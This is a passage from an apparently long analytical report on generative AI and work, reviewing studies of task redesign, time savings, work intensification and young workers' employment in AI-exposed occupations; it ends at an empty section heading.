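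The theory's second condition, that demand responds strongly to a falling price, is not enough to protect an occupation once a machine can supply the whole product. People surely translate far more text than they did in 2010 because translation has become cheaper, but translators still lost out because most of the extra text went through software alone. Typists lost out in the same way when everyone began to type. An occupation in this position can grow only if customers want more of the versions that still need a person, such as a contract checked by a legal translator.

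Separability also can't explain why web developers gained in 2023 while translators on the same platform lost, since both sold individual jobs. Many clients could probably use a machine translation as it was, whereas ChatGPT could write parts of a website but clients still needed someone to put them together. Clients may also have had a longer list of websites they wanted but couldn't afford. The platform data don't distinguish between these explanations.

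Breast screening in Europe could soon provide a better test of the theory. The number of mammograms depends mostly on which age groups a programme invites, so making them cheaper to read won't raise it much. The law also now allows software to read normal mammograms without a radiologist. If programmes adopt the software widely, the theory predicts that they will eventually need fewer radiologists for screening, even if hospitals keep hiring them for other work.

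## Has generative AI changed the mix of tasks in a job?

Bookkeeping clerks and secretaries kept their job titles for decades while computers changed their daily work. Generative AI could be changing office jobs in the same way, and headcounts wouldn't show it. People might divide their time differently among the same tasks, or they might drop some tasks and take on others under the same job title, which is called job redesign. So far there is good evidence that AI saves people time on particular tasks, but much weaker evidence that employers in general have redesigned jobs.

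### Office workers with an AI assistant

Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave some of their employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. It can summarise a long chain of emails, draft a reply or list the decisions made in a meeting. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 people for six months, half of whom got access by lottery. Microsoft's programs recorded how long each person spent on email, but the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote.

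Dillon and colleagues report that in the second half of the trial, people who used Copilot (80% of those with access) spent two fewer hours a week on email. Participants had spent 11.7 hours a week on email before, so its share of a 40-hour week would fall from 29% to 24%. They replied to about as many conversations as before, which suggests they did the same work faster.

The rest of their work hardly changed. They spent as long in meetings as people without Copilot, even though they used it most in meetings, and they didn't clearly take charge of more documents. Dillon and colleagues detected no shift in the number or mix of people's tasks.

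The evidence is stronger for meetings than for documents. In an earlier version of the analysis, among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the plausible effect on meetings ranged from about 2 minutes less a week to 25 minutes more, so Copilot can't have shortened meetings by much. For documents, it ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about a fifth, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase. The trial also wouldn't have detected a switch from drafting routine reports to writing sales plans, because both count as time in a word processor.

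Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed only what they could change alone. People can get through their own email faster without anyone's agreement, but they need colleagues to agree before shortening a weekly meeting or handing over responsibility for a report. Firms could buy no more than 300 licences each, and the typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. The results were similar in teams with more licences, but even in those teams an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. The trial is therefore good evidence about giving a few people an assistant in an otherwise unchanged workplace, but provides little evidence about employers that reorganise work around AI.

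Employers already seemed to affect how much people used Copilot. At one firm, people with access used it in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A person's firm predicted their use better than their industry or previous work patterns did.

### What European workers say about their tasks

The Copilot trial covered office workers at firms keen to try a new product. Henseke uses a survey of about 36,600 workers of all kinds in 35 European countries. In that survey, 24% of workers said technology had removed some of their tasks, and 34% said it had created new ones. Generative AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones.

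AI may not have caused these differences. The questions were about technology in general, so a move to new accounting software would count. People in an office that is changing its software may also be quicker to try a chatbot. Henseke therefore sorted people who use computers at work into 344 groups by occupation and country. He predicted each group's AI use from how exposed its occupation was to AI and how common AI use was in the rest of the country. If AI changes people's tasks, the gap in reported change between two occupations, such as managers and clerical staff, should depend on how much their exposure differs and how widely their country uses AI.

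Henseke found no detectable effect of AI use on the mix of tasks. Where AI use was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers reporting lost tasks was 2.5 points lower and the share reporting new tasks was 1 point higher, but either difference could be due to chance.

For lost tasks, the plausible range barely extends above zero, which rules out an effect as large as the 13-point gap between users and non-users. For new tasks, the range runs from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher. The estimate of one extra worker with new tasks for every ten extra AI users matches what the 10-point gap would imply if AI had caused all of it. It is also compatible with a Danish finding, cited by Henseke, that about 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI. When Henseke also accounted for how many people worked from home, the estimate for new tasks fell to almost zero but became less certain.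 The survey therefore gives some reason to think that AI hadn't taken many tasks away from people, but it doesn't settle whether AI had given them new ones.

Most of the survey dates from early 2024, and it did not distinguish people who used AI occasionally from those who relied on it all day. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI then rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The tools have changed even more, because agents can now carry out long assignments. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Henseke's findings probably describe the period when people fitted chatbots into existing jobs.

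### What employers ask for in job advertisements

An employer may find it easier to change a job when hiring for it than when somebody is already doing it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) looks for such changes in 9.4 million US job advertisements, sampled from the 188 million posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model listed three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and another rated each task by Eloundou and colleagues' test of whether AI could at least halve the time it takes. The researchers turned the ratings into an exposure score with the same β formula, giving double weight to tasks that need specialised skills. They judged every advertisement by the same standard, so a change in the average score reflects what employers asked for rather than improvements in AI.

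The average score was 0.58 in finance and insurance and 0.24 in hotels and restaurants. Across all advertisements, it peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell through 2023 to 0.378 and then partly recovered. The fall means that employers asked for slightly less of the work that AI can speed up. They could have done this by hiring for different jobs (reallocation) or by changing the tasks within each job (redesign).

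Suppose employers advertise equally often for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.6, and event organisers, with an exposure of 0.2. Later, they advertise for fewer copywriters, and expect those they hire to spend less time drafting and more time interviewing customers:

| | Share of advertisements before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
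| Event organisers | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All advertisements | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Average exposure falls by 0.08. To divide up the fall, Wang and colleagues use a formula in which w is a job's share of advertisements, E is its exposure, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Each sum runs over all jobs:

change = Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

We calculate the effect of reallocation by changing the shares and keeping the old exposures, which gives −0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.04. We calculate the effect of redesign by changing the exposures and keeping the old shares, which gives 0.5 × −0.1 = −0.05. These add up to −0.09, which is too large a fall because we calculated the redesign effect as if half of all advertisements were still for copywriters, when only 40% are. The interaction, −0.1 × −0.1 = +0.01, corrects for this.

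Wang and colleagues applied the formula to about 25,000 combinations of occupation, industry and seniority, comparing each quarter with 2021. From the third quarter of 2023, reallocation accounted for an average of 52% of the fall in exposure, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. Unlike in the copywriting example, the interaction made the fall larger, which means that, on balance, employers were advertising more of the jobs whose exposure was falling, or fewer of those whose exposure was rising.

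Redesign therefore explains a large part of the fall, but the fall was small. Average exposure dropped by only 0.037 from its peak to its lowest point, so redesign can account for at most about 0.015. Exposure would drop by roughly that much if one job advertisement in seven replaced one of ten equally important tasks with something AI can't speed up.

AI may not have caused all of this either. The average began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. The Federal Reserve was then raising interest rates sharply, and many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to rates. Wang and colleagues cite research by Iscenko and Millet that makes this point. Higher rates could easily explain why employers hired for different jobs, and the later partial recovery fits that explanation.

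Employers have no obvious reason to rewrite the tasks within a job because of interest rates, so the redesign figure is better evidence of an effect of AI. But some of the measured redesign may be reallocation between employers. If software start-ups cut hiring more than large consultancies did, the average advertisement for a programmer in professional services would change even if no employer changed its own advertisements. Employers can also reword an advertisement without changing the work. The redesign effect also appeared by the third quarter of 2023, which is surprisingly early for many firms to have reorganised their work around AI, although a version of ChatGPT for businesses arrived at about the same time.

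A smaller study, *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026), found a similar pattern in about 157,000 job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Mentions of AI skills increased, while mentions of routine tasks such as data entry decreased. However, the data combine a dozen collections from different websites, countries and years, and several contain only AI jobs, so much of the trend could come from which collection covers which year.

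Employers seem to have adjusted junior and senior jobs differently. Wang and colleagues found that reallocation accounted for 71% of the change in senior advertisements, while the change in junior ones was split more evenly among reallocation, redesign and interaction. Among highly exposed occupations, exposure fell most in junior advertisements. These comparisons leave out most of the data, because the researchers classed the 87% of advertisements that didn't clearly state a level as intermediate.

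### A company full of AI agents

Job advertisements can't show what people do once they start work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines work at a single employer, the AI company that makes Claude. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account from 华尔街见闻, the study used employment records, calendars, logs of AI use, measures of output, the forms on which interviewers score job candidates, and 17 interviews. An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and on 53 interviews.

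AI agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among research staff the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These ratios don't measure how much of the work agents do, because one person can run several agents at once and discard most of their output.

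Engineers did submit more changes to the company's code, however, with 5.1 times as many per person as in December 2025. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that adopters added much more code after they started using agents. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But engineers weren't randomly assigned to use agents, as the researchers acknowledge, so those whose projects suited agents may have adopted them first.

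Much of the remaining work consists of managing agents. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person to respond, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an account of the study in Fortune. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many employees instead build tools to track their agents and check their progress. This work, called "meta-work" in the study, grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude.

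Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much bigger change than the same share of sessions. The figure is a share of sessions, which doesn't measure how many hours people spend supervising agents, since some sessions need far more attention than others. Calendars give a more direct measure of time spent in meetings, which rose 20% in a year for the median employee. Part of this increase came from the company's growth and from hiring more non-technical staff, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody.

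These findings fit the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in safety-critical systems since the early 1980s. As Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the idea is that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. He also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The agents spend most of their time waiting, which does little harm if much of what they could produce isn't worth having.

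Some Anthropic employees' tasks changed almost completely. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that Claude users see. In spring 2026 the team began using AI for this, and its members moved on to writing instructions and tests for AI models. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025.

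Junior people also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, down from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and of its technical staff, down from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these are shares of a growing workforce, as the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments tripled too, they now employ twice as many junior people as before (3 × 14 ÷ 21 = 2). A company that stayed the same size would have had to cut a third of its junior technical jobs to see the same fall in their share of staff.

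There is some evidence that AI caused the shift. 华尔街见闻 reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior staff numbers also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. That makes sense if agents do more of the execution, although a company might also want more experienced people as it grows.

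Anthropic sells the product whose effects it describes, and according to the Guardian, the company could have been weeks away from listing its shares when the study came out. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the company's motives and framing. The hiring figures come from employment records, so they are less open to exaggeration than opinions, but the company chose which figures to publish.

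Anthropic is also unlike most employers. Its staff build AI, and one of them described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, so their heavy use of it partly reflects company policy. Because the company is growing fast, people whose tasks disappear can move into new jobs, which makes redesign less painful. An insurer with a stable workforce might have dismissed the writers whose work AI took over.

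### How all of these findings can be right

The Copilot trial and Anthropic's study differ in almost every respect that could affect the result. In 2023 and 2024, Copilot helped with one email or document at a time, and its users worked mostly with people who didn't have it. In 2026, Anthropic's agents could carry out long assignments, and nearly everything else in the workplace had changed too. If Dillon and colleagues are right that tasks change only when coworkers change together, we should expect tasks to have changed little in the trial and a lot at Anthropic.

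Averages can also hide large changes in a few places. Suppose that 2% of workers are at firms where AI has replaced half of each worker's tasks with new ones, and that nothing has changed elsewhere. The average worker's mix of tasks would have changed by only 1%, which would be hard to detect in a national survey even though the change would be obvious at those firms. Bick and colleagues find that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so the average mix of tasks in an occupation can change little even if it has many enthusiastic users.

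Job advertisements may show redesign sooner than surveys of employees, because they describe only jobs that employers are trying to fill. A firm could stop asking new analysts to write summaries while its current analysts go on writing them. Surveys may also miss small changes. Wang and colleagues could detect a shift of 0.015 in exposure because they had millions of advertisements, but someone whose job changed by that much might well tell an interviewer that it hadn't changed.

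The findings would conflict if a study of whole organisations using today's agents still found that people's tasks stayed the same. To test this, researchers could give agents to randomly chosen departments and record what everyone in them, including new recruits, works on for a year or more. Anthropic's experience suggests that they would find substantial changes in programming, but it is a much weaker guide to departments where most of the work is talking with customers or has to be done in person.

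## Does the time AI saves go to higher-value work?

Office workers with Microsoft 365 Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email, but Microsoft's records didn't show what they did with most of that time. Many people hope AI will take over the drudgery and leave them the creative work. Whether the saved time goes to higher-value work depends partly on the definition of "higher-value", which could mean better paid, closer to the main purpose of the job, more creative, or what the worker would rather do.

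Higher-value work can mean work that pays better, is worth more to the employer, or is closer to what drew the worker to the job, and these don't always go together. A nurse who spends less time on records and more with patients does more of the job's core work for the same pay. A designer who becomes a manager earns more but spends less time designing. If AI writes a marketer's slogans and she checks them for mistakes, her employer may get more work from her each day, but she loses the part of the job she liked best.

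### Where Danish workers' time went

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have some of the best data on this because they can check what workers say about AI against official records. In late 2024, they and Statistics Denmark surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can speed up at least one task, including accounting, teaching and software development. They invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces replied. The researchers then linked each reply to monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation.

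Users chose a range for the time they saved on days when they used a chatbot. The researchers picked a value within each range and adjusted it for how often the person used a chatbot. Someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved 15 to 60 minutes that day counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The average user saved 3%, which is about 14 minutes a day.

| Occupation | Work hours saved | Spent saved time on other tasks | Spent it on more of the same task | Said AI made them more creative | Said AI raised job satisfaction |
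|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Journalists | 2.5% | 85% | 29% | 47% | 13% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 49% | 19% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 46% | 13% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 48% | 20% |

The two columns on where the time went cover only users who saved time, and people could give several answers. Only 7% reported taking more breaks and 6% having more leisure. Some employees may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks, but it seems clear that most of the saved time went back into work. However, the survey didn't measure whether the other tasks were more valuable. An accountant who spends less time on letters, for example, could be using that time to advise clients or to file invoices.

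About half of users said chatbots made them more creative, but only a fifth said they were more satisfied with their jobs.

About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots also took on new tasks because of AI. The share was about 17% among users whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company chatbot or offered training. Roughly two-fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas with AI, a third involved checking its output or making sure people used it properly, and a quarter involved fitting it into workplace routines.

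Marketing professionals described prompting a chatbot repeatedly to get advertising copy. This is partly creative work, although the chatbot does the writing. Teachers also had new work, but few would call it the creative part of their job. Many described trying to detect homework that AI had written. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

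### Whether the new work paid better

If AI moved people into much more valuable work, we would expect some of them to earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how chatbot users' and non-users' pay changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found no difference by the end of 2024. Users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not, but these gaps existed before the release. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots used about as much labour as before, to within 2%, and employed the same share of early-career workers.

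Almost 98% of users said that AI hadn't affected their pay, which agrees with the records. Their work could still have become more valuable if employers kept the gain or passed it on to customers. The gain would also be hard to detect in pay if people saved only 3% of their time. Even if they spent all of that time on work worth twice as much as usual, their output would be worth only about 6% more. If a third of that gain reached their pay, they would earn 2% more, which is at the edge of what the study could detect.

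This explanation doesn't work for people who reported saving more than an hour a day, or at least an eighth of their working time, because their pay didn't rise either. Pay in many of these Danish jobs is flexible enough to respond, since most of the workers negotiate with their employers every year. So either employers captured nearly all of the gain, or these workers overestimated it.

Danish chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users after ChatGPT's release. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. AI may have helped some of them learn the new job. But people often change occupation to earn more, and the 12-point figure compares users who moved with everyone else rather than with non-users who also moved. Newcomers to an occupation also have more questions to ask a chatbot,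 so the move may have led them to use AI.

### Developers with an AI coding assistant

The evidence of a shift to core work is clearer in open-source software, which anyone can use and improve. The code-sharing site GitHub gave developers on highly ranked projects free access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type and is a different product from the Copilot for office workers. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, found that access led developers to do more coding and less project management. According to MIT Sloan, the study covered 187,000 developers from a year before Copilot's launch to two years after it, and those with access cut their project management by 24.9%.

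Coding is the core of a developer's job, and these developers probably preferred it to managing projects. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, notes that open-source developers often spend more time managing projects than they would like. With Copilot they also did more exploratory work, so the change looks like an improvement in three of the four senses of "higher-value". The effects were larger for less able developers, who presumably needed more help from others before.

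However, open-source developers mostly choose their own tasks, and no manager assigns them more work when they save time. Their experience shows how people use saved time when they are free to decide, which most employees aren't.

Part of the shift also came from developers working alone. MIT IDE's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025) explains that they could now do by themselves some work that used to require several people to communicate. A developer benefits from not having to wait for a colleague's answer, but the colleague may have learned something from the question, and a project can suffer if everyone writes code and nobody coordinates it. GitHub activity records show that developers spent their effort differently, but not whether their software got better.

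### Longer and busier working days

AI could also lengthen the working day if people respond to being more productive by taking on more work. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for this effect in the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did on one day in 15-minute blocks. They left out the technology industry to focus on people who use AI rather than build it.

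Between 2022 and 2023, working hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to generative AI. They rose by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, with a similar loss of leisure. From 2004 to 2023, using a broader measure of exposure based on AI patents, the same difference in ranking was associated with 2.25 extra hours, or 1.15 after also accounting for permanent differences between occupations. People mostly gave up time for relaxing, socialising and travel, while their screen time stayed about the same.

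The 3.75-hour estimate is implausibly large as an effect of chatbots. Suppose half the people in the more exposed occupation used AI in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed one did. If non-users' hours stayed the same, each user would have to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce that average. Jiang and colleagues measure exposure to AI rather than use, so other changes in office jobs that year could have contributed, such as employers calling staff back from working at home. Danish users' hours changed by less than 2%, or under an hour a week, although payroll records could easily miss unpaid evening work. The long-run figure of about an hour is more believable, but most of the years it covers came before generative AI.

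A study of one American technology company suggests how the extra work builds up. Between April and December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye observed its roughly 200 employees two days a week, followed their internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, they report that people worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked at more times of day. Employees sent prompts during lunch and meetings, or just before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Many ran several AI tasks at once and had to keep checking on them. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

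One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

Some of the additional work was the kind people hope AI will free up time for. Designers and product managers started writing code, and many employees enjoyed doing work they used to leave to others. But engineers then had to review, correct and sometimes finish their colleagues' code. A survey of designers alone would pick up the benefit of more interesting work but miss the chores it created for engineers.

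Even the people who enjoyed the work had mixed feelings. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees described a sense of momentum when using AI, but said they were busier and more stretched when they looked back over their work as a whole. The study has no comparison group, and a technology company might have become busier in 2025 anyway. It is good evidence of how AI can intensify work, but it doesn't show how common this is.

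### How well people know what they save

Most estimates of time savings rely on people's own judgement, which can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

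To estimate how much time AI saved, people have to guess how long the same task would have taken without it, and they never find out whether they guessed right. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel quicker than writing the code themselves, because waiting takes less effort.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. METR thinks both estimates probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made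 it harder to recruit people who didn't want to work without AI.

Agents made it hard to time tasks reliably. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't easily say how long either task had taken.

More recent surveys give much higher figures. According to the investor network Angels Den, technical workers in a survey METR (2026) published in May typically said AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, which METR suspects is because they had the earlier trial's results in mind. That trial shows that people can feel faster when they are slower, though it doesn't prove that developers still overestimate AI's help.

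The gap between speed and value is a clue to where the time goes. If people could do everything three times as fast and filled the saved time with equally useful work, value would triple too. One reason it might not is that AI makes less important tasks worth doing. Suppose an analyst's time costs $50 an hour, and a chart that takes two hours to make would be worth $60 to the firm. Without AI, the chart costs $100 and nobody makes it. With AI, it takes half an hour and costs $25, so the analyst makes it and the firm gains $35. The analyst might report saving an hour and a half, worth $75, but without AI no one would have spent that time on the chart.

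Making the chart is a good use of half an hour, even though it wasn't important enough to bother with before. People can therefore spend saved time on less important tasks without wasting it. This is nearly the opposite of the usual promise that AI will do minor tasks so people can move on to major ones.

### What software records show

Records that software collects automatically don't depend on anyone's memory. CircleCI, a service that tests code before companies release it, analysed 28 million automated test runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, but that the typical team's activity on its main branch, the shared code that a product is usually built from, fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Developers appear to be producing more code than their teams can check and use, and some of the time they save on writing seems to go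 to repairs. But these figures don't separate teams that use agents heavily from those that don't, so other causes are possible.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated how long an experienced developer would have needed to produce each contributor's daily output without AI. For a small but growing share of these daily outputs, the estimate was more than 24 hours. No one could do that much unaided in a day, so this is stronger evidence of a real gain in output than a survey answer. However, the estimates came from AI models, and they measure how hard the code would be to reproduce, not how useful it is.

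Neither set of records covers the rest of a developer's day. At Anthropic, where employees have used a growing share of their Claude sessions to manage their agents, some of the time saved on coding clearly goes to supervision. To find out how much, researchers would have to record agent users' whole days, including time spent reading, waiting and in meetings. METR has proposed combining surveys with studies of this kind, and said in its February progress report that it is also interested in having software analyse transcripts of coding agents' work.

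### Who decides what happens to the saved time

A freelancer paid per logo can finish early and take the afternoon off, at least until clients learn how quickly the work now goes and offer less. An employee with fixed hours usually has to fill the time with other work, and the employer has the final say over what that is. The Danish results fit this. New tasks were about twice as common where employers promoted AI, and training programmes were especially associated with new responsibilities, though those employers may also have been reorganising work for other reasons.

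Employers can influence how employees use the time AI saves without giving orders. At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, employees chose each additional task themselves. As they saw how much their colleagues were getting done, they gradually came to expect the extra effort from each other. An employee who used the saved time to think carefully, or to go home, would have looked slow.

People can resist longer hours more easily when they have other good job options. Jiang and colleagues found that exposure to AI was associated with a larger increase in hours where a few employers dominated hiring, which makes it harder to leave for a better job. The increase was also larger in industries with strong competition for customers, where firms may have to pass the gains on through lower prices or better service. After many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations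 exposed to AI that monitors workers. These are correlations, but we would expect them if bargaining power affects who benefits from saved time.

It also matters whether the worker controls the AI. Henseke cites a Danish study by Holm and Lorenz, from before generative AI, which found that workers who got instructions from AI tended to have a tighter pace of work and less autonomy. But in high-skilled occupations, AI use was associated with more skilled work.

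If AI saves a hospital's nurses half an hour a day on records, the hospital can let them spend that time with their patients or assign each nurse more patients. The nurses might well prefer more time with each patient, but the hospital sets the staffing levels.

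## Have workers in AI-exposed occupations lost jobs or pay?

Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users' pay and hours had hardly changed by the end of 2024. US payroll records through mid-2026 show that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has held up fairly well overall. Researchers disagree about whether AI has made it harder for people in their early twenties to enter those occupations. Much of the disagreement is about a 19% employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs.

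### The workforce as a whole

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, their share of total employment would be shrinking. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for such a shift in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, describes a mostly stable labour market.

In newer records, employment has grown slightly more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the rest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted US occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' β exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across their whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. That group is therefore about 2% smaller than if it had grown at the average rate (1.04 ÷ 1.06 = 0.98).

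Layoffs were also rare. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that new claims for unemployment insurance stayed below 200,000 a week for two straight weeks in September 2026. Vacancies on the job site Indeed had just risen above their year-earlier level for the first time in almost four years. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California by Hyman and others that found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

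Job losses in a small group could easily go unnoticed in totals like these. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll sample, so a 10% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 1%.

### Pay

Employers who need less of an occupation's work could hold down its pay instead of cutting jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, claim in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that this is already happening. They compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, classifying some as highly exposed to AI based on records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. They estimate that real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They put the cost to 5.8 million workers at $28 billion a year.

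That comes to about $4,800 per worker, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the 6.7% seems to describe a loss of pay rather than a slightly lower growth rate. If pay had been growing by 2% a year, reducing that rate by 6.7% would cost the same worker only about $100 in the first year. A loss of $4,800 each within about two years would be surprisingly large for a technology involved in about 6% of work hours.

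Edlich and Slok report a 24.3% decline for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, but no significant effect on top earners. This is also surprising, because some of the heaviest users of AI are in computing and research, which generally pay well. Few service occupations can have had enough AI use to count as highly exposed, so the 24.3% may depend on a handful of them.

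Comparisons of this kind are also limited by the wage data. The usual source of yearly pay for hundreds of US occupations is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational wage survey, which the bureau designed to measure wages at one time, not to track them. The survey pools three years of responses to get enough answers for small occupations. Its May 2024 estimates include answers from as early as November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so a sudden change in pay would show up late and only in part. The bureau also revised its list of occupations and its estimation method during the years that Apollo's paper covers. If a revision moves well-paid people from one occupation to another, average pay in both can change without any change in individual wages.

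Payroll records are better for this because they follow the same people from month to month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew at much the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with one employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but for older workers as well as young ones. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear link with exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers usually avoid cutting base pay. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence against a loss as large as Apollo's, but could miss a smaller one.

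### The payroll records of young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues named their August 2025 paper after the canaries that miners used to carry, which collapsed from poisonous gas before people did, because young workers might be the first that AI affects. They revised the paper a year later with new data.

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers kept only the firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, leaving 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. About 30% of workers had no title on record, so where possible the researchers used a title from the same person's earlier or later records.

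They then compared the two most exposed groups of occupations with the other three. The more exposed occupations include accountants, lawyers, receptionists, software developers and customer service representatives. The less exposed ones include nurses, cashiers, plumbers and cleaners.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, so 89% of the original number remained. In the less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Dividing one by the other shows how far the first group has fallen behind:

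0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of young people in the more exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

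Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11%, not 19%. The rest of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, much of which may have nothing to do with AI. Hospitals, for example, need more nurses as the population ages.

The comparison can also count the same person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each start with 1,000 young workers, and AI leads firms to hire 50 fewer people for the exposed jobs. If all 50 take less exposed jobs instead, the groups end up with 950 and 1,050 workers. The exposed group is then 9.5% smaller than the other group (950 ÷ 1,050 = 0.905), although only 5% fewer people do exposed work and none of the 50 is unemployed.

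### Fewer recruits rather than more dismissals

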